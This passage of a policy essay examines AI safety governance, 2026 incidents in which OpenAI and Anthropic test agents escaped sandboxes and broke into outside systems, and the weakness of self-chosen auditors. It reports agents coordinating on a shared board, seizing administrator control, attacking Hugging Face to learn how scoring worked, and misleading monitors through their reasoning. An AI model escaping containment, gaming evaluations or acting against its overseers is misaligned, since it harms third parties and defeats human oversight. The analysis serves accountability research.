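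Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, defends the law's lack of detail. As Gallagher summarises his view, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. OpenAI's changes to its own tests support this view. By the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had repeatedly added new simulated attacks and replaced some of its older hacking challenges because they were too easy. A pass mark that legislators set in 2025 could have been useless a year later.

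But Ball's argument is about who should write the standards, and it does not justify a company keeping its most detailed rules out of the document it must legally obey. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards and suggests accounting as a model. AI has no equivalent of the US accounting system, in which a specialist non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so companies do not write the rules that auditors apply to them.

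The voluntary documents are also not always strict. Before SB 53 took effect, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that "The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". The framework's rules on decisions give that conclusion some support. An internal advisory group recommends whether to release a model, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review the decision but doesn't have to, and the board itself can reverse it. Moving this framework into the legal document would make more of OpenAI's promises enforceable but would not remove that discretion.

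### What the state has done

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no enforcement action under SB 53 over either dispute was publicly known. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on another company, but under other laws.

The lack of a public case does not show that the state accepts OpenAI's position. The state may have evidence that the Midas Project lacks. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, the risk at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Employees who work on serious safety risks can also report violations to the Attorney General, and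 the law forbids their employer to retaliate.

From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report about what such employees have disclosed. The information will be anonymised and combined, so readers may not be able to tell whether any of it concerns OpenAI.

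## Test environments that were said to be isolated

Some tests that developers report in their system cards are themselves dangerous. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer removes many of the safeguards found in customers' versions and tells the model to break into a computer. The test runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the attack away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems.

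### What OpenAI had said about its tests

California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* summarises OpenAI's earlier public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out. This is an opponent's summary, but OpenAI still defended the sandbox after the incident, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" it.

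According to OpenAI's technical report from August, each test ran in its own container, with separate controls on what the container could reach over the network. Some tests were supposed to have no internet access. Most agents were supposed to work alone, with no way to contact each other.

OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors on the cybersecurity tests in which the incident occurred. These programs read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag signs of trouble. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's most important training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. The models in the cybersecurity tests had unusually few safeguards and were doing unusually risky work, but they had less of this supervision than the coding agents staff used for everyday programming.

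### Six weeks of warnings

The problem began during training runs in May, when agents that could not complete a task started leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service. It continued in a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden text, the "flag", to prove that the attack worked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass.

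The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
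| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and began closing the routes they knew about |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face |

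METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents found the message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which California says lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

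Agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and the flags alone would have been enough.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents as the attackers. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same events. OpenAI told the public the next day.

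According to California, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas in OpenAI's report, the discovery came from the company's own alert. In both accounts, OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

The figures on agents are fairly reliable because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Their remit largely excluded the warnings in May and June and OpenAI's own investigation, so most of the table relies on the company's own account. However, a company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed.

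### Isolation, monitoring and the decision to carry on

In May, OpenAI's isolation was an operating control in that it blocked direct connections to the internet, but it failed to contain the models because they found previously unknown flaws in supporting software. This is means-ends decoupling. OpenAI had a good excuse for it at first, but the excuse became weaker with each warning. Although the particular flaws were new, ExploitGym measures whether models can find and use flaws, so OpenAI had reason to expect that the models might try to exploit the sandbox itself.

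By late May one team had seen evidence that the isolation was failing. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the failure in July did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. This differs slightly from the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, in which people tactfully avoid looking, because people at OpenAI did look but what they saw did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

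The gap in monitoring is a better candidate for policy-practice decoupling. OpenAI had built monitors and used them elsewhere, but they did not cover these tests. Whether that broke a policy depends on what the policy covered. California alleges that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for continuous, robust monitoring that the company failed to implement, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it had concentrated on internal coding and less on research, which describes its practice but doesn't establish what it had promised.

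The decision on 27 June looks more like an error of judgement. The alarm worked, staff investigated, and somebody concluded that the test could continue. If OpenAI had a rule for when to stop a test, the on-call staff either did not know it or did not think it applied. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test.

A quick attempt to open a website from inside the sandbox would probably not have revealed the problem, because direct access was blocked. After the repairs in early July, even the agents' first attempts to get out by an old route failed. An alarm on any successful outside connection would have been more likely to reveal it, because the agents reached a public website early on 8 July, about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, in tests that were supposed to have no such access.

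OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used the incident to improve its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour.

### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its sandboxes could not contain the models. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegations.

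California's case rests on two general laws rather than on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against a danger to the community at large. Headwaters Wire reports that California wants a court order, the surrender of gains, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation.

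A deception claim requires the court to compare what OpenAI told people with what it did, a comparison that decoupled organisations usually avoid. It could also lead companies to promise less. The nuisance claim avoids that drawback because a company can endanger the public without having promised anything.

OpenAI's August account predates the suit but addresses part of it. The company conceded that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. In its defence, it cited the previously unknown flaws and said that the attack did not affect customer data and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI should have foreseen the exact method, but a poor one to the charge that it carried on after its agents had got out.

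The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national law against unfair and deceptive practices, is also investigating. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on incidents and safeguards. The FTC may therefore treat a statement about safe testing much as it would a claim about a product. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the agency could still decide that neither company deceived anyone.

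### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began the review and stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

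All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. This is only Anthropic's account, since Irregular had not finished its own investigation at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

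The false statement that Claude was offline made matters worse, because Claude could treat each real system as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company, found a real one with the same name online, and took credentials and data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used credentials stolen from one of them. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

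Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. The company noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got out | They exploited unknown flaws in supporting software | They used a connection left open by mistake |
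| Earliest case in the company's account | 26 May 2026 | January 2026 |
| When staff first noticed | Around the same time, but the tests continued | 23 July, when they reviewed old tests |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, and customers of two other services | Three organisations in the July account, and others in the fourth incident |

The open connection itself is best described as a plain error. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about it before July, and the company does not mention an earlier rule requiring staff to check. But the error lasted for months because each company seems to have assumed that the setup was right. New York's Office for the Aging trusted its vendor in much the same way. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense".

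Although it would not have revealed the problem at OpenAI, a quick attempt to load a public web page from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed this one. Anthropic lists a check of all internet paths among the steps that could have exposed the problem sooner.

What it mostly did was review a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a sample is a poor way to find something this rare. With six bad runs among 141,006, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one is

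1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The true chance may have been higher, since an attentive reviewer could also have spotted harmless internet use in other runs. Even so, testing the connection does not require waiting for a model to misuse it.

### When the models' own reasoning misleads

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since withdrawn that reading and now believes that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

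The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but it only partly explains the damage. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking for an open connection would not have prevented those actions.

Both companies favour monitoring as a remedy. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the attack as simulated. Such a monitor can run on every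 test and pass an audit that checks only whether it runs, yet still miss the worst case. Anthropic reports that its separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch these behaviours reliably.

### What a count of incidents can show

California writes that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Sources differ on how many of these incidents the company had disclosed. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28, while Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 as undisclosed. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

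OpenAI's 80 and Anthropic's four are counts of different things. Anthropic's figure covers break-ins at real organisations and leaves out milder cases, such as tests in which models took advantage of a badly configured sandbox without harming anyone outside. OpenAI's figure may or may not include many events of that kind. Nobody can work out whose sandboxes are safer without a shared definition and the number of tests each company searched.

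An incident is still better evidence about a control than a policy is, because it shows how the control performed when it was tested. The absence of known incidents is much weaker evidence, because a developer that had never searched its transcripts could truthfully report none. Anthropic knew of no such break-ins until 23 July, six months after the earliest one.

This puts honest companies at a disadvantage, much as disclosure-based scoring rewards those that publish the most flattering documents. OpenAI's admission now appears in a lawsuit against it. METR acknowledged that, while editing its report, it had tried to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. One remedy would be to require every developer to search its test records and report the results in the same way, so that a careful search no longer makes a company look worse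 than its competitors.

### The changes both companies announced

OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July and put its largest planned training run on hold. It is moving risky tests into more strongly isolated machines, with two separate layers of network protection. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, staff might well have paused the test that set off the alert on 27 June.

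Some of these measures exist and others are only planned, but OpenAI's technical report does not always separate the two. Under "Changes made", for example, it lists a tool that OpenAI "is developing" to quickly shut down tests across the company. A count of controls based on these labels would therefore include one that was not yet usable.

Anthropic paused outside partners' tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Partners must verify the sandbox before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run live. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since models facing an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for a solution. Anthropic built a system that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person. It also searched its recent internal tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes, none of which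 had led to a break-in to outside systems. The search is modest evidence that someone is now checking the controls, although Anthropic conducted it itself.

Under one of its new rules, Anthropic asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording described a control that nobody had tested, while the new instruction still makes sense if the sandbox turns out to have internet access.

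Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Mills reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing.

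## Whether outside auditors close the gap

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outsiders see more of their testing, and in December 2026 six American companies agreed to hire safety auditors. An outsider can notice what a company has missed or would rather not publish. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. The disputed allegation that Delve supplied audit conclusions in advance is an extreme example.

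### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factory audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Plants usually chose and paid their own auditors. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator, which could order the plant to close. Auditors who reported many violations could expect to lose clients to auditors who reported fewer.

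Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these terms for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to this treatment group and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

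Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. More than half of the clean reports were therefore false. The reported readings tended to fall just below the limit.

The new terms made auditors 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. They evidently knew how to take an accurate reading and did so when the terms rewarded it. Plants audited under the new terms also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

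The treatment combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have done little without the repeat checks. The pooled fee also covered the cost of a proper audit, which market fees often did not. The plants had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator received them and could act on them. Equally honest reports might have changed nothing if only the plants' managers had read them.

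### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Most of the AI industry's promises are voluntary, unlike Gujarat's audits, which were compulsory. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when voluntary promises lead to better compliance, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to finding and reporting their own violations.

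Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because regular inspections give all facilities a continuing reason to keep their commitments, while a facility that volunteers under a direct threat may only want the threat to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records followed through less often. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

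This study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because facilities chose whether to commit, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. The result for poor compliers is still a reason to doubt that a voluntary pledge will reform the companies that most need it.

### A reviewer who agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic published the latest, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

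METR staff assessed the section on misalignment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

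The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring Anthropic on its disclosures would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, and could not have known it. This is good evidence that inside access helps, even though the reviewers relied on the internal report alone and did not examine Anthropic's systems.

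The outside reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low. A yes-or-no score would record that agreement but miss the reason for it, which is the most important part of the review. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it grows more capable, whereas a model that is safe because of good monitoring may stay safe for longer. The reviewers' agreement is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's controls would hold against a more capable model.

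In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported it.

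The May review led to some changes. METR published an updated version alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Getting a miscounted answer corrected is useful, but it achieves less than getting a weak control repaired.

### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

In November METR examined a different question, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research may leave developers less time to test each model and build safeguards for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

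METR's team had much more access than the October reviewers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

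Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

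Readers cannot check much of what METR found, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

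Outside assessments don't always involve this much redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November subject was more commercially sensitive, since a competitor would learn more from how Anthropic speeds up its research than from how it monitors its agents.

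METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public report from August. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in that report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's numbers that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before on one indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

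At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes 23.6 months of progress in a year, and at twice the old pace it makes 24. The difference is less than two weeks, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The public sentence may have been literally true, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But it led readers to think Anthropic was more confident than it was that the figure was below two.

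Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore did not concede in the filing that its July models might have crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic might have reached it anyway.

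Anthropic has changed the terms of its outside reviews. For the October review, it could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November documents, it could redact only non-public information. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" so that evaluators would understand its systems nearly as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

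### What six companies agreed with the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would extend outside auditing to more companies. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

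The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

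The controls are supposed to monitor models and make sure they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access is a fairly good description of the summer's failures. But the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

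The table compares these terms with those in Gujarat and with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | Gujarat, usual arrangement | Gujarat, treatment | METR at Anthropic | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | Each company |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | METR takes no payment, but gets free use of models | Presumably each company |
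| Who rechecks the work | No systematic check | Independent staff, for a random sample | Nobody outside | Nobody, under the terms announced so far |
| What standard applies | Legal pollution limits | The same limits | METR's own judgement of the risk | Minimum internal standards, due a month after the auditors |

The accord's rules for choosing auditors, paying them and rechecking their work are closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. Its standard is also weaker than in either arrangement because companies write it themselves, which Gujarat's plants could not do with their pollution limits.

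Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for factories, because many firms can measure dust in a chimney but few can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Even with only a few approved evaluators, choosing one at random would stop a company from picking the most lenient.

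It seems easier for six companies to pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, much as the Brennan Center proposed for the election pledges. Anthropic accepts part of the principle, since it says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR goes further by refusing payment, but it still needs companies' permission to look inside. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. A company could respond to a harsh review by not inviting METR back. METR's reviews of Anthropic have still been critical, so there is little sign that this risk has made it timid, but a less principled evaluator could be more lenient.

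The AI industry could also do more rechecking than Gujarat did. Suppose a second team rechecks one in five audits at random. An auditor who falsifies ten reports then has a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. An auditor with a single client and one report a year has only a 20% chance. Random sampling therefore deters much less when there are six companies than when there are hundreds of plants. But six is also few enough to recheck every audit, if the companies would let a second team in. Nobody has announced a plan to do that.

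The outlook is mixed under Short and Toffel's conditions. The accord the companies signed contains no explicit threat of sanctions, which is a good sign. However, no regulator regularly inspects their controls, although California and the Federal Trade Commission have begun investigating particular companies after the fact. The companies' past compliance also varies. SpaceX now owns xAI, which released a model that exceeded xAI's published limit on lying, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company with such a record is less likely to follow through.

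### Clean reports against easy standards

Even a perfectly independent auditor may achieve little if the standard requires little. For example, one signatory's minimum standard might require it to "monitor agents during testing". The signatory could meet that standard with a program that reads one transcript in every hundred, a week after each test. An auditor who checked the logs and confirmed that the program ran every week would issue a clean report. The report would be accurate, even though an agent that broke out of its sandbox would most likely have gone unnoticed. The audit would rule out policy-practice decoupling but not means-ends decoupling. It may even make matters worse, since customers and legislators will probably read "passed an independent audit" as "safe".

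The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a more demanding kind of audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define it as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information.

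Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The researchers recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. On this scale, a signatory could not present a two-week document review as equivalent to months of work with access to its systems.

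Assurance levels measure how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how much the standard requires. For example, an auditor could establish with near certainty that the hypothetical monitor reads one transcript in a hundred without assessing whether that is enough. The second part of AVERI's definition addresses this by calling for evaluation against outside standards, but the industry has few standards specific enough for a company to fail.

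In its reviews of Anthropic, METR assessed whether the risk was low and whether the evidence supported that conclusion, as well as whether Anthropic had followed its own rules. It could therefore agree with the company and still find its monitoring weak. But such judgements are hard to recheck. Two teams may disagree about whether a model's misalignment would have shown up in testing even if both are competent and honest, whereas very different measurements of the dust from one chimney would mean that somebody had made a mistake or lied.

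Auditors could both run narrow tests and judge whether those tests cover the right dangers. A second team can repeat a narrow test, such as whether a sandbox blocks outside connections or whether a monitor catches a planted attack, and get a result that is hard to dispute. Judging coverage is more open-ended, and readers can assess that judgement better if they see the reasons for it. The signatories could help in January by publishing their minimum standards in full, before any auditor reports on them. Outsiders could then ask why a company had promised to read, for example, one transcript in a hundred.
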